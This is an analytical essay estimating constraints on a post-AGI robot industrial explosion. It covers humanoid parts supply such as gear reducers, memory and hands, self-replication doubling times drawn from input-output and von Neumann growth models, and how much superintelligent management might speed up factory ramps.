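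The main computer runs the AI that interprets camera images and plans the robot's movements. More than 80% of humanoids in development use Nvidia's Jetson Thor, according to Humanoid.guide. McKinsey sees no current shortage of suitable chips. The problem, it says, is that robot makers have to combine parts designed for other purposes into a system that reacts quickly and is safe around people.

Robot makers could run short of memory in a much larger ramp-up. Jetson Thor has 128 GB, about 16 times as much as an ordinary phone with 8 GB. Twelve million robots with one Jetson Thor each would need as much memory as about 190 million phones. Suppliers could probably provide that, but at a higher price. A billion robots would need as much as 16 billion phones, which is more than ten years of phone production, and robot makers would have to outbid data centers for it. Robots that have smaller computers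 or send some of the work to a data center would need less.

### Other buyers and spare parts

Component ceilings are too high in one respect, because other industries would keep buying the same parts. Harmonic Drive Systems can make 220,000 strain wave gears a month, but it set aside 90,000 of those for carmakers. Robot dogs also use planetary reducers. Denain and Rivière's ceilings imply four per robot dog, so the 81,000 robot dogs made in 2025 took about 11% of the world's supply.

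Cycloidal reducers would be the hardest to redirect to humanoid robots, because industrial robot arms may use nearly all of them. The world makes about 3.5 cycloidal reducers for every such arm, and Nabtesco sells them mainly for medium-sized and large industrial robots. A government could order suppliers to send the reducers to humanoid makers, but then factories would get fewer of the arms that help make cars, machines and other robots.

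If humanoid makers could buy only a fifth of the planetary and cycloidal reducers, they could build at most 100,000 robots a year. China's industry ministry expects Chinese companies to make that many in 2026. If they do so without severe shortages, either reducer supply has already grown or the typical humanoid uses fewer precision gears than Denain and Rivière assume.

Repairs would also use up parts. Humanoid.guide estimates that humanoids run for 2,000 to 5,000 hours between failures, compared with at least 50,000 for mature industrial robots. A humanoid working day and night would break down about two to four times a year. Some of those repairs would need a new gear or motor, so as the number of robots grew, repairs would take up more of the parts supply unless the robots became more reliable.

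Political restrictions could lower the limits further. Humanoid.guide calculates that the parts for Tesla's Optimus would cost $131,000 without Chinese suppliers and $46,000 with them. The price of actuators, the motor-and-gear units that move the joints, would rise by 163%, mainly because manufacturers would lose access to Chinese grinding capacity. A rich company could pay that for a few robots, but if every Western maker tried to buy from the same few non-Chinese suppliers at once, some would get no parts at any price.

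### Hands

Hands could change the calculation more than any other design choice. The News International's *Study reveals Germany's edge in humanoid robot parts* (2026) reports that a humanoid has more than 40 joints, each with a motor, a gearbox, a bearing and a sensor. Denain and Rivière assume a fairly simple robot with 22 reducers and without very dexterous hands. If every robot had 40 reducers, in the same proportions, the ceiling would fall from 500,000 to 275,000.

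Tesla's current Optimus has about 50 actuators in each hand, according to Denain and Rivière, but McKinsey counts 50 in the two hands together and 28 in the rest of the body. If every hand actuator needed its own small reducer, the total for Denain and Rivière's robot would rise from 22 to 72 using McKinsey's count (3.3 times as many), or to 122 with 50 actuators in each hand (5.5 times as many). Denain and Rivière estimate that demand for reducers could triple or more if much of the industry adopted hands like these.

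By McKinsey's count, Tesla's planned line for a million robots a year would need 78 million actuators, while the world makes about 17 million reducers of the three main types. The comparison isn't exact, because some of Tesla's actuators use screws instead of reducers, and those in the fingers need tiny gears that existing reducer plants may not be able to make. Tesla or its suppliers would have to build most of the needed capacity from scratch.

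Besides the quantities needed, hands and sensors pose technical problems. *Renaissance of hardware*, from the German manufacturing research institute Fraunhofer IPA, calls flexible hands the biggest current bottleneck for humanoids. *The Humanoid Hardware Value Chain* (Bezold, Moehlenkamp et al., 2026) describes the touch sensors in hands as often too fragile for continuous factory work. According to McKinsey, the force sensors in wrists and ankles are also slow to make because workers have to calibrate them carefully and few factories have automated the process.

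Competition in China has nevertheless halved the cost of robot hands, according to *China's price war cuts humanoid robot hand costs in half* (Liao, 2026), though the price of precision parts has been harder to bring down. This suggests that few companies can make a hand's most precise parts, even though many can now design and assemble one.

Many robots could do without such hands. Denain and Rivière expect much of the early demand to come from warehouses, logistics and light manufacturing, where a simpler hand is often enough. They also note that the American company Physical Intelligence has trained robots to do high-precision tasks with simple grippers. Better AI could therefore reduce the number of scarce parts in each robot, which is an important advantage in the scenarios with superintelligence. A simple gripper would still be a handicap for a robot that had to do all of a machinist's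 or an electrician's work.

### New designs and new capacity

Manufacturers could also change how they make the gears. The German car-parts company Schaeffler has developed a way to press strain wave gears into shape instead of cutting them, according to The Robot Report's *Schaeffler plans to mass produce gearboxes for humanoid robots in 2027* (2026). This shortens steps from minutes to seconds, and Schaeffler says the gears perform about as well as machined ones. It has made more than 2 million pressed gears over ten years and plans to start large-scale production for humanoids in 2027.

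If the method works as well as Schaeffler says, a shortage of precision grinders would matter much less. But Schaeffler expects costs to fall by only a little over 25%, so making the gears must still take a lot of other work. The gears also haven't yet had years of use in walking robots.

Another way around the shortage is to use fewer gears. A direct-drive motor turns the joint without a reducer, and a quasi-direct drive pairs a strong motor with a small amount of gearing. HKEX's *Industry Overview*, part of a draft listing document from an actuator company, presents quasi-direct drives as suitable for humanoids. Direct-drive units made up less than 2% of global robot actuator sales in 2025, so they are not yet a large source of supply.

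They also shift demand to other materials. A motor with little or no gearing has to produce more torque itself, so it usually needs to be larger, with more copper and magnets. It also gets hotter, because doubling a motor's torque roughly quadruples the heat. This trade might make sense for a Chinese company with cheap magnets and a long wait for reducers, but less so for an American company that needs a license to import magnets.

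Robot makers have not yet settled on a standard design. This makes it easier for them to swap one part for another, but it discourages suppliers from investing in machinery that makes parts for only one design. McKinsey describes a standoff in which suppliers wait for large, predictable orders before they build dedicated lines, while robots stay too expensive to sell in the numbers that would generate those orders. A sudden surge in demand would probably end the standoff, since robot makers could then promise to buy everything a supplier made.

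Denain and Rivière expect reducer makers to respond strongly. Reducers need accuracy to within micrometers, while chips need nanometer accuracy and clean rooms. Chinese reducer makers accept low profits, invest heavily and work close to their customers, as solar and battery companies did. Leaderdrive, for example, wants to sell shares in Hong Kong partly to pay for more capacity, according to Gasgoo's *Leaderdrive Plans Hong Kong IPO*.

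Without a surge in demand, Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030, which they think would support 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year. If demand surges at the end of 2027, they consider a 10- to 30-fold increase by the end of 2030 plausible, which would be enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year.

The 12 million humanoids a year in *AI 2027* falls in the upper part of that range. Reaching it would require suppliers to expand production of all three types of reducer together, and the robots would need fairly simple hands. If dexterous hands tripled the number of reducers in each robot, the same 10- to 30-fold increase would support only about 1.7 to 5 million humanoids a year.

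## How fast could robots and factories copy themselves?

Once robots do all the work in mines and factories, the speed of an industrial explosion depends on how long the machines take to build a second set. Most researchers who have estimated this for today's technology get about a year. Their methods differ, but the estimates aren't fully independent. Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting one of their two methods, and Binder cites their result as agreeing with his.

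### A factory's weight in cars

To support its one-year doubling time for a self-sufficient robot economy, *AI 2027* compares the weight of a car factory with the weight of the cars it makes. Tesla's Shanghai plant can make about 950,000 cars a year. At roughly 1.6 tons each, those cars weigh 1.5 million tons in total, more than the plant itself. If the plant could make factory parts as easily as cars, it would produce a second plant in less than a year.

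But a robot economy would also have to copy the suppliers, from steel mills to seat factories, that account for most of the weight of what the plant produces. Suppose, for illustration, that the plant weighs 1 million tons and that the mines, mills, power stations and parts factories behind it weigh another 4 million. The plant alone would produce its own weight in eight months, but the whole chain would need more than three years to produce its own.

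As in Todd's estimate, weight is also a poor guide to how hard something is to make. A ton of gear grinders takes far more work to make than a ton of cars, while a ton of a factory's concrete and steel beams takes less, so the true time could be shorter or longer than a year.

### Factories that pay for themselves

Davidson and Hadshar compare money instead of weight, which allows for the difference between a concrete floor and a grinding machine. They ask how long a factory takes to produce as much value as its buildings and equipment are worth:

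payback time = value of physical capital ÷ value added each year

Value added is what a factory's products sell for, minus the materials and services it bought to make them. In 2022, American manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of capital, so the payback time was about 2.1 years. (The research note gives both figures in billions, but they must be trillions, because private companies in the United States own about $27 trillion of equipment and structures. It also prints the fraction upside down in a table. Neither slip affects the result.)

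The doubling time differs slightly from the payback time of 2.1 years. If each new machine starts making more machines at once, capital grows at a rate of 1/2.1, or 0.48 a year, and doubles in about 1.4 years. If a tenth of the capital also wears out each year, the rate falls to 0.38 and the doubling time rises to 1.8 years. The two corrections nearly cancel, so "about two years" is a fair reading of the data.

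Davidson and Hadshar shorten their estimate from two years to "roughly 1 year or less" by assuming that AI management would make factories two to four times as productive. They also count smaller effects, including the time it takes to build complex factories and the calculation's omission of wages, which are very roughly half the cost of making capital goods. They think robots working through the night would more than make up for the cost of replacing the workers. Without the management gain, the estimate stays close to two years.

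### Robots that pay for themselves

Their other method starts with a humanoid that can do any manual job. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. The robot works three times as many hours and, under good AI direction, does twice as much per hour, so its work is worth $240,000 a year. If it costs $100,000 to make, it pays for itself in five months:

$100,000 ÷ $240,000 a year ≈ 0.42 years

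The estimated time depends heavily on the robot's price. Davidson and Hadshar give a range of $30,000 to $150,000, which implies six weeks to seven and a half months. Binder also gets six weeks, assuming a $30,000 robot that works around the clock and replaces labor that costs $30 an hour.

The robot population would take more than five months to double, even though a $100,000 robot that earns $240,000 a year recovers its cost in that time, because the $100,000 includes only a small part of the cost of the factory. If a factory lasts ten years, its owner charges about a tenth of its cost to each year's robots. If the number of robots is to double every year, the owner has to charge the full cost of a new factory to each year's robots, so the factory cost per robot rises tenfold. A one-year doubling is therefore affordable only if the factory accounts for less than about 16% of the robot's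 present cost. With a two-year doubling, the factory cost per robot rises only fivefold and each robot earns $480,000 over the two years, so the factory could account for almost all of the present cost. Building factories quickly also makes them more expensive.

Davidson and Hadshar lengthen their estimate to one to two years for these reasons. They then shorten it to about a year or less because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose salaries are part of the robot's cost. They put less weight on this method than on the other.

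*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that robots could multiply faster than they pay for themselves, because investors would put outside money into something so profitable. Until the market was saturated, growth would be limited by how fast companies could build robots. On the other hand, the $240,000 is based on what human labor costs now, and each robot's work would fetch less once there were hundreds of millions of them.

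Davidson and Hadshar's research note gives two different initial doubling times for the stock of robots. The main text and summary table give around a year, while the appendix ends with "a few years". They probably meant a year, because the appendix has just listed reasons to expect a shorter time, such as human help and the reuse of existing factories. The difference affects how their view compares with *AI 2027*. One reader on LessWrong took them to expect an explosion perhaps two to four times slower than the scenario's. Either doubling time would be a big change from the most recent doubling of the world's robot stock, which took six years.

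### Von Neumann's maximum growth rate

Neither method covers the whole supply chain. More factories need more power stations, mines and railways, which also tie up capital. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to find the fastest rate at which an entire economy can grow when it uses its own products to expand.

Imagine an economy with only steel mills and machine factories, which use the same kind of machine. In a mill, one machine makes 10 tons of steel a year. In a factory, one machine makes 2 new machines a year, each containing 5 tons of steel. Robots do the work for free and nothing wears out. The economy's growth depends on how it divides its machines between the two, as the table shows for every 100 machines.

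| Machines in factories | Machines in mills | New machines the factories could make | New machines the steel allows | Growth of the stock in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 40 | 160 | 40 |
| 50 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 80 | 20 | 160 | 40 | 40 |

The stock of machines grows fastest when half of them make steel and half work in the factories, because any other split leaves either steel unused or factories idle. At an even split, each machine adds one new machine a year. Since the new machines start work immediately, the maximum growth rate is 1.0 a year and the stock doubles about every eight months. If a tenth of the machines wore out each year, the rate would fall to 0.9.

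With hundreds of industries, the same balance becomes a matrix equation:

x = Ax + Dx + gKx

Here x lists the output of every industry. Ax is what the industries use up, such as the steel in a machine, and Dx is what replaces worn-out equipment. K lists the buildings and equipment each industry needs per unit of yearly output, so gKx is the new capital required for every industry to grow at the rate g. The maximum growth rate is the only g that satisfies the equation with every industry producing a positive amount. QuantEcon's *Von Neumann Growth Model (and a Generalization)* describes a more general version, using a list of activities with one table of what each consumes and another of what each produces.

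Robots and factories can copy themselves only at a finite rate, even if labor costs nothing. Vienneau (2014) explains this in *Even If Workers Could Live On Air*, using the example of robots that make robots. A steel mill with free labor, for instance, still can't produce more steel than its furnaces can melt.

Construction delays lower the maximum, because the machines starting work today come from the smaller economy that existed when builders ordered them. If p is the growth rate without a delay and L is the delay in years, then

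g = p × e^(−gL)

For the two-industry economy, p is 1.0. A six-month delay lowers the growth rate g to 0.70 and lengthens the doubling time from 8 months to 12. A two-year delay lowers g to 0.43 and lengthens the doubling time to nearly 20 months. With a delay that long, more productive machines help less. If every machine produced twice as much, the doubling time would fall only to 14 months.

### Binder's calculation

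Binder applied von Neumann's method to input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. Wassily Leontief developed these tables in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used them to project America's steel needs for 1950 to within a couple of percent. The American government's tables for 2017 cover 402 industries. Binder finds that a fully automated economy using the production methods they record could double its output about once a year, with each doubling taking well under two years if construction delays are included.

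*The AI Industrial Explosion*, his series of technical papers, contains the full calculation, which uses 398 of the industries and adds two new ones, robots and computing. A $30,000 robot working around the clock replaces about four full-time workers, and one server with its share of a data center replaces about 130. The table shows how many months the whole automated economy takes to double its output. Each row keeps the assumptions above it and adds more.

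| Assumption | Present working hours | Wartime emergency hours | Every hour of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labor | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| Robots and computers at cost | 15 | 11 | 7 |
| Mining and fossil fuels cost more | 16 | 12 | 7 |
| Construction and delivery delays | 18 | 14 | 9 |
| Part of output goes to consumers | 36 | 26 | 15 |

Binder expects a robot economy to fall somewhere between the last two columns. The emergency column assumes heavier use of factories than most achieved in the Second World War. At the end of 1942, the median American airframe plant was still running at about half of its round-the-clock capacity. But those plants were short of workers, and robots would not need shifts.

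The delays in the table average six months for buildings and one month for equipment. The six-month figure is less optimistic than it sounds, because builders commit materials gradually. If a factory takes a year to build, the average beam or machine sits idle for only about six months.

The tables for other countries give similar results. Across 16 industrial countries, excluding Ireland and Britain because of data problems, the doubling time with free labor averages 1.3 years and ranges from 1.0 in France and Finland to 1.8 in Germany. Binder could not find reliable data for China, but he expects it would grow somewhat faster because its industry uses more labor and less capital.

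Two claims in his shorter essay are more optimistic than the technical papers. He writes that a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would not significantly affect growth, but in his own table it lengthens the doubling time at present working hours from 1.2 years to 2.1. Robots might well cost more than $30,000, since one estimate puts the parts alone for Tesla's Optimus robot at $46,000, even with Chinese suppliers. The essay also gives a doubling time of 20 months for an economy that reinvests half its output, which is twice the doubling time without construction delays. With delays and similar consumption, the technical papers give 26 months at emergency hours.

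### Why the first years are slower

An economy can grow at the maximum rate only if it has the right mix of industries, and today's economy is far from that mix. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, machinery makes up 1.1% of American output but would make up 17% in the fastest-growing mix. Construction would rise from about 5% to 20% and metal production from 0.6% to 7%. Robots would make up only 1.4%. Like the two-industry economy, America has too few machines in its machine factories, but most of its other machines are in shops, hospitals and houses instead of steel mills.

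The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how long the change would take, using a simpler table of 71 industries and keeping people's consumption at or above today's level. In this estimate, machinery and metal production double within months. Electricity and other utilities are the slowest of the important industries to expand, and Binder uses them as a measure of the whole economy's size.

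| Working hours | Average construction delay | Most that can be reinvested | Years until utilities double | Years until they quadruple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | None | Everything above today's consumption | 4.3 | 6.2 |
| Emergency | None | Everything above today's consumption | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| Emergency | 6 months | 50% of output | 4.3 | 6.6 |
| Emergency | 1 year | 30% of output | 6.7 | More than 10 |

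He thinks the first doubling would most plausibly take four to five years. The second would take about half as long, because by then the economy would have the machinery it lacked at the start.

A smaller initial investment would delay the explosion only modestly. In a simplified version of the model, investors put a fixed share of GDP into a self-copying robot sector each year. Total output doubles in about five years if that share is 13%, roughly what America now invests in physical capital, and in about twelve if it is 0.1%. The robot sector doubles about once a year, so each halving of the investment adds about a year, and going from 13% to 0.1% takes about seven halvings.

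Binder finds that taking apart existing buildings and equipment would save a few months at most, because people still need most of them and a house contains little that a factory can use. In *AI 2027*, the robot economy grows much faster at first by buying equipment from the human economy. Both could be right, because a small industrial zone can double by buying a few thousand existing machine tools without increasing the total stock of equipment.

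The number of robots can therefore grow much faster than the economy. At emergency hours, Binder's model has more than 20 million robots in use after about four years and hundreds of millions after eight. As a check, he compares this with the 5 to 15 million humanoids a year that Denain and Rivière consider plausible by the end of 2030 after a surge in demand. Their figure is annual output rather than robots in use, and it fits Binder's path only at the top of the range. If output grew steadily to 15 million a year over the three years after the surge began, roughly 8 to 10 million robots would be in use at the end of 2030, and the total would pass 20 million during the following year.

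His method is also weakest for the early robot ramp. In a table of 71 industries, precision gear grinders are in the same category as pumps and conveyor belts. The calculation treats a dollar of machinery capacity as equally useful for making any of them, but a conveyor belt factory would need new equipment and a lot of practice to make a grinder accurate to a few micrometers. The calculation also finds the best possible path, as though one planner were directing every investment in the country with perfect foresight. Real companies would misjudge some investments, as Chinese solar companies did when they built too many module lines and too few polysilicon plants.

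### Could each doubling be faster than the last?

If robots become easier to make as companies make more of them, each doubling of the stock takes less time. If the cost of a robot halves, the same factories and workers can make twice as many, so the growth rate of the stock doubles. Davidson and Hadshar estimate this effect with experience curves, which show how many times production must double before costs halve. Other researchers' estimates range from 0.2 doublings for computer chips to 10 for some chemicals, energy technologies and farm products, with 3 for the whole economy. The only figure for robots is 1, from the investment firm ARK Invest, which doesn't publish its data. Davidson and Hadshar settle on one to five doublings.

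The width of that range matters a lot. If the growth rate doubles after every n doublings of the stock, each doubling takes 2^(−1/n) times as long as the one before it, or 79% as long for n = 3. The first doubling in the table takes one year.

| Doublings of stock needed to double the growth rate | Years to grow about a thousandfold (10 doublings) | Length of the next doubling |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 10 | 1 year |
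| 5 | 5.8 | 3 months |
| 3 | 4.4 | 5 weeks |
| 1 | 2.0 | 9 hours |

The last row is physically absurd. Davidson and Hadshar get a similarly absurd result when they extend their curves to the largest robot population the Earth could power. If robots used 5% of the sunlight reaching the planet and needed 100 watts each, there could be 100 trillion of them, a billion times the number of humanoids ever made when Davidson and Hadshar wrote. At that population, their most optimistic curve gives a doubling time of less than a second, and their middle estimate is a few hours. Learning would have to slow down long before the population got that large.

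Humanoids are new enough that their cumulative production can double many times quickly, but the steel mills, buildings and power lines they depend on are established technologies whose cumulative production would take longer to double. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that one type of capital that improves slowly with experience could hold back everything else.

The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives a stronger reason for doubt. It applies the same calculation to US input-output tables going back to 1947 and finds that the maximum growth rate with free labor has more than halved since then. Manufacturers mostly learned to save labor, often by buying more machinery for each unit of output, which made the economy slower at copying its own capital. Falling prices for past products therefore don't show that robot factories would copy themselves faster. With nearly free labor,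 engineers would presumably work on saving capital instead, but no experience curve measures how quickly they would succeed.

The same history suggests that a robot economy could grow faster without new inventions by returning to older methods that used more workers and fewer machines. It could also do without offices, drivers' cabs and payroll departments, and build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. Durability matters less when an economy doubles every year, because a machine that lasts 30 years is a negligible part of the total for most of its life. Binder estimates that such changes would cut the doubling time to between four and eight months.

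Binder is confident about the offices but much less confident about substituting machines for labor. Economists have measured how companies respond to small changes in wages, but robots might do a worker's job for about 8% of the present wage. Nobody has seen how companies would reorganize a steel mill if labor costs fell 92%, and Binder warns readers not to take those results too seriously.

He addresses this by using methods that factories actually used in the past. For goods that have changed little since 1947, such as electricity and aluminum, the model uses the cheapest production method from any of five years between 1947 and 2017. With only the most comparable goods, and without the offices, the doubling time is about seven months. This is better evidence than extrapolating from small wage changes, though it still assumes that robots could do everything a 1947 workforce did and that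 factories from different eras could supply each other.

### Flies, rats and solar panels

Living things show that physical systems can copy themselves in far less than a year. The bacterium *Vibrio natriegens* can double in less than ten minutes, and duckweed, a small floating plant, in less than two days, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. Davidson and Hadshar think bacteria may be too simple to rebuild a modern economy, so they look at animals with brains instead. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar take days or weeks as the shortest possible doubling time for robots.

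Flies show that something complicated can be built quickly, but they eat rotting fruit, which already contains most of the molecules they need. A robot factory has to start with ore. Flies also don't make electricity or smelt steel, and their population stops growing when the fruit runs out.

An engineer who read *The AI Industrial Explosion* roughly estimated that a machine shop that makes all its own machines would double in about a year with human staff. Running day and night would shorten that time, but making everything smaller would shorten it most. Most industrial processes run N times faster when everything is N times smaller, though ovens and electric motors are exceptions. With machines a fifth of normal size, the shop would double in about five weeks. Its products would weigh only 1/125 as much, so the small machines would eventually have to build larger ones.

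Energy gives a firmer limit. A solar panel must produce as much energy as it took to make before it can power the making of a second panel. In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder calculates that an economy running on today's solar panels could double no faster than about every 17 months, with electricity as the bottleneck. He then designs a minimal solar grid with thin panels that last one year instead of 25. That grid could double in about 16 days, counting batteries, 1,000 km of power lines, the factories that make it all and supply-chain delays.

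This is a limit on one industry rather than a forecast for the economy. The design needs a kind of solar cell that no one has produced on a large scale. Binder also says that chips, vehicles and robots might take longer to copy than the power supply because their supply chains are longer. For the first few years of an industrial explosion, today's factories and panels are a better guide to copying speed than the minimal grid or the fruit fly.

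### Missing tasks, raw materials and customers

All of these estimates assume that machines can do every job. The economists Jones and Tonetti describe production as a chain limited by its weak links. They calculate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, 87% of the growth in productivity up to 2023 would have disappeared, even if machines had improved just as much. Robots that did most factory jobs very well but could not do a few of them might therefore add much less than the estimates suggest.

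Binder replies that people could move into whatever jobs were left. If one task in 20 still needed humans, everyone could do that task, and output could grow 20-fold before workers ran short. He thinks AI systems would probably have automated the last tasks by then. Twentyfold growth is a little over four doublings, enough for a very large industrial explosion. But people would need time to learn the remaining jobs, and jobs such as calibrating sensors or working out why a new production line keeps stopping might be the hardest to learn. The reply is therefore convincing over a decade but less so over the first year or two.

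*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) considers nine counterarguments, including production bottlenecks. Raw materials are the most obvious bottleneck. Mining is only about 1% of American output, so it could become much more expensive without slowing growth by much. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that if metal mines needed two to three times as much equipment per ton, the maximum growth rate would fall only from 0.79 to about 0.77 a year. Copper is the main concern among the common metals. Ore now contains about 0.5% copper, and an economy ten times as large would have to mine ore with about 0.15%, close to the point where extraction becomes extremely expensive. Aluminum can replace copper in most wiring, though motors would be somewhat bulkier.

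Robots also need dysprosium, a rare earth that keeps magnets strong at high temperatures. To get enough, miners might have to process 50 to 100 times its weight in unwanted rare earths. Oil would run short first, because quadrupling the economy would use up most of what is left. An economy that replaced fossil fuels with solar or nuclear power would double about every 17 or 18 months instead of every 11, not counting delays. Raw materials would therefore slow growth without stopping it, but the calculation leaves out the years it usually takes to open a new mine.

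One reader commenting on *The AI Industrial Explosion* expected chip factories to be the main bottleneck because they are extremely complex and slow to build. Binder answered that chips are a small share of the capital a robot economy needs, so such an economy could spend more on them and start earlier. He conceded that he might have missed a chip shortage because his data combine chips with other products. The data hide a shortage of gear grinders for the same reason.

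Another reader questioned the demand for all this output, asking "who is buying a car every other day?" Others answered that factories could keep growing without consumers if governments were in an arms race, or if the people who controlled the AI systems had some vast project of their own. Binder similarly argues that if two countries start out equal and one reinvests everything while the other consumes half, the first will soon be far ahead, so neither can safely reinvest less.

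Such pressure might not be enough, because the industrial explosion in Binder's calculations happens only if governments allow it and owners reinvest a large share of what their machines make, year after year. The person who reposted Moorhouse's (2026) interview with Binder about the series, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but reveal very little about how likely it is.

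## How much could superintelligent management speed up a ramp?

Estimates of how much superintelligent managers could speed up a robot ramp range from twofold to tenfold. All of them rely heavily on guesswork, and they measure different things.

| Source | Estimate | What would improve | Evidence offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | 5 times faster | Speed of converting factories, compared with the Second World War | Gaps between fast and slow companies |
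| Todd | 2–10 times faster | Speed of the whole ramp, compared with past ramps | General reasons only |
| Davidson and Hadshar | 10 times as much | Physical output, as a one-time gain | Productivity gaps between workers and between firms |

The factor of five probably comes from a comparison of two rocket companies. Three months before *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo wrote in the discussion of *Once robots can do physical jobs* that SpaceX seemed to be moving about five times faster than its competitor Blue Origin. He thought a superintelligence would be at least as far above Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, as Musk is above a typical competitor.

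As a further comparison, *AI 2027* cites Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's statement that Musk had built one of the world's largest data centers in about 10% of the usual time. Kokotajlo and colleagues take this "with a massive grain of salt" and write that they would otherwise have projected much faster growth.

These examples suggest that ordinary projects contain a lot of avoidable delay. But both compare a famously fast manager with slower ones, and neither involves a production ramp. A data center is finished once its computers run, whereas the staff of a new robot factory still have to learn to make robots. Musk also manages the Optimus ramp, and he expects it to be slow. If his companies have already cut most of their avoidable delay, a better manager would have less left to cut.

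Todd gives two reasons for his range: advanced AI could manage factory construction, and the first humanoids could build more factories around the clock. In the later discussion, he doubted that robot workers would matter much at first, because plenty of people are available. If he is right, management would have to provide most of the early speed-up. Todd and Kokotajlo discussed the factor of five with each other, so their estimates aren't independent.

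Epoch AI's *The Missing Half of AI Futurism Debates* calls for engineering studies that specify what the AI systems can do, but identifies only one public example, Binder's minimal solar grid. No such study supports the speed-up factors for robot factories.

### AI-directed human labour

Davidson and Hadshar's estimate has more evidence behind it. They multiply three gains: workers become twice as productive, companies run three times as well, and twice as many people do manual work. That makes 12, which they round down to 10. They think this could happen "within a few years". A tenfold rise over three years means an annual multiplier of about 2.2, but the gain doesn't continue after that.

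The doubling for workers is based on differences in pay and on studies of how much output varies between people in the same job. In one study of mostly manual jobs, the standard deviation was about 20% of average output. A worker three standard deviations above average, roughly one in 740, would produce 1 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6 times the average. A similar study implies 1.9 times. Both figures assume a normal distribution. One critic objected that AI direction could achieve much more if a few workers are many times better than everyone else. The reply was that studies usually find normal distributions, except in elite knowledge work.

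For companies, Davidson and Hadshar use three papers in which a firm two standard deviations above average is 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive as the average firm. They stop at two standard deviations because AI advice can't quickly improve a firm's equipment. They cite no study for the doubling of the manual workforce.

Multiplying the first two gains probably counts some of the same improvement twice, since good firms are productive partly because they hire and train good workers. A bigger problem is that machines can only run so many hours. If a machine runs a third of the year's hours, running it nonstop triples its output, and any further gain has to come from faster work, less scrap or more machines. Tenfold output would therefore require a lot of new equipment in most factories. When Davidson and Hadshar apply the gains from better workers and firms to the doubling time of robot factories,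 they use a factor of two to four instead of six, because new factories are hard to build quickly.

People might also refuse to work this way. In Asterisk's discussion, Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation group METR thought an AI-run economy might need a few thousand humans, wearing cameras and following instructions through earpieces, if millions of robots did most of the work. The journalist Timothy B. Lee guessed tens of millions, because somebody has to be at the mine in Chile or up the telephone pole when a robot can't finish the job. He hoped people wouldn't put up with such close direction, but he expected it to be technically possible at least a decade before robots could do everything people do, which fits Davidson and Hadshar's order of stages.

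### Which steps could go faster?

A factory project includes steps that are mostly thinking and steps that are mostly waiting for something physical. The table gives a rough division.

| Step | What better planning could save | What sets the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Most drawing, simulation and revision | Running prototypes until they fail |
| Permits | Nearly all of it, if officials agree | No physical limit |
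| Ordering machines | Late orders and wrong specifications | Time to build each machine |
| Construction | Idle crews and missing materials | Order of work, hardening of concrete |
| Installation | Waiting for specialists | Moving, aligning and connecting machines |
| Trial runs | Poorly chosen tests | Making and measuring enough parts |
| Training | Most of it | Practice at skilled handwork |
| Fault-finding | The search for causes | Waiting for rare faults to appear |

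For design, Kokotajlo imagined a superintelligence studying two decades of data from companies such as Tesla, Ford and Boston Dynamics, and producing a blueprint and a refitting plan within a week. Kokotajlo and colleagues accept that a superintelligence designing robots would still need physical experiments, though far fewer than human experts need. Some of those experiments are slow. Testing whether a new elbow joint lasts 5,000 hours, for example, means running it day and night for about seven months. Heavier loads can shorten the test, or a company can ship the robots without waiting and replace the elbows later.

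Permits can take a long time, but in the scenarios governments waive the permit rules. A government could do that for human managers too, so the time saved shouldn't count as a benefit of superintelligence.

Delivery times for machines range from weeks for standard equipment to more than a year for specialized items, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion*. A good planner could order earlier, find used machines or persuade suppliers to serve it first. But moving one factory up the queue delays another, so it does little for a country trying to equip 20 factories at once.

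Most factories take one to two years to build, but Tesla's Shanghai plant took 168 days. *The AI Industrial Explosion* guesses that robot crews working around the clock, with AI-optimized logistics, could finish in three to six months. That would be two to eight times as fast as ordinary construction, but at most about twice as fast as Shanghai. Davidson and Hadshar think that building a factory in weeks would cost far more and probably require significant new technology.

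AI-directed labour could help most with installation and repairs. A reader in the *Once robots can do physical jobs* discussion described flights to Monterrey, Mexico, on which perhaps 80% of the passengers seemed to be technicians, many of them going to service equipment in the city's new factories. One broken robot motor might require two technicians for three days. If an AI system could guide a local worker through the repair by phone, the technicians would not need to travel, though the factory would still need the spare part. Training can overlap with construction, as Denain and Rivière point out, so shortening it may not bring the opening date forward.

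Rare faults are the hardest to fix quickly. If one robot in 1,000 has a particular fault and a factory makes 400 robots a week, the fault appears about once every two and a half weeks. To be 95% sure from output alone that a repair has worked, engineers need about 3,000 consecutive robots without the fault, which takes seven and a half weeks. A superintelligence that understood the cause might skip most of that wait, and it could work on many faults at once.

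The 2026 evidence from real factories is indirect. AgiBot set up its later robot workstations in Nanchang roughly 9 to 17 times faster than the first, which had taken four months. Ordinary engineers did this by reusing what they had learned. They must have spent most of the first four months working out what to do, and a superintelligence could save that kind of time. But a workstation is a small project that needs no new building. UBTECH and Siemens' simulation of the Liuzhou workshop may also have saved time, but nobody can tell how much without an identical factory planned in the usual way.

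### Adding up the steps

If planning takes a share p of a project's time and becomes s times faster, the speed-up of the whole project is

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. If planning takes half the time and becomes instant, p is 0.5, p ÷ s is zero, and the project is only twice as fast. For instant planning alone to make the project five times as fast, planning would have to take up 80% of the time. If planning takes up only half, a fivefold speedup also requires the physical steps to go 2.5 times as fast. The formula treats the steps as a sequence, so it leaves out the time a good planner can save by overlapping them.

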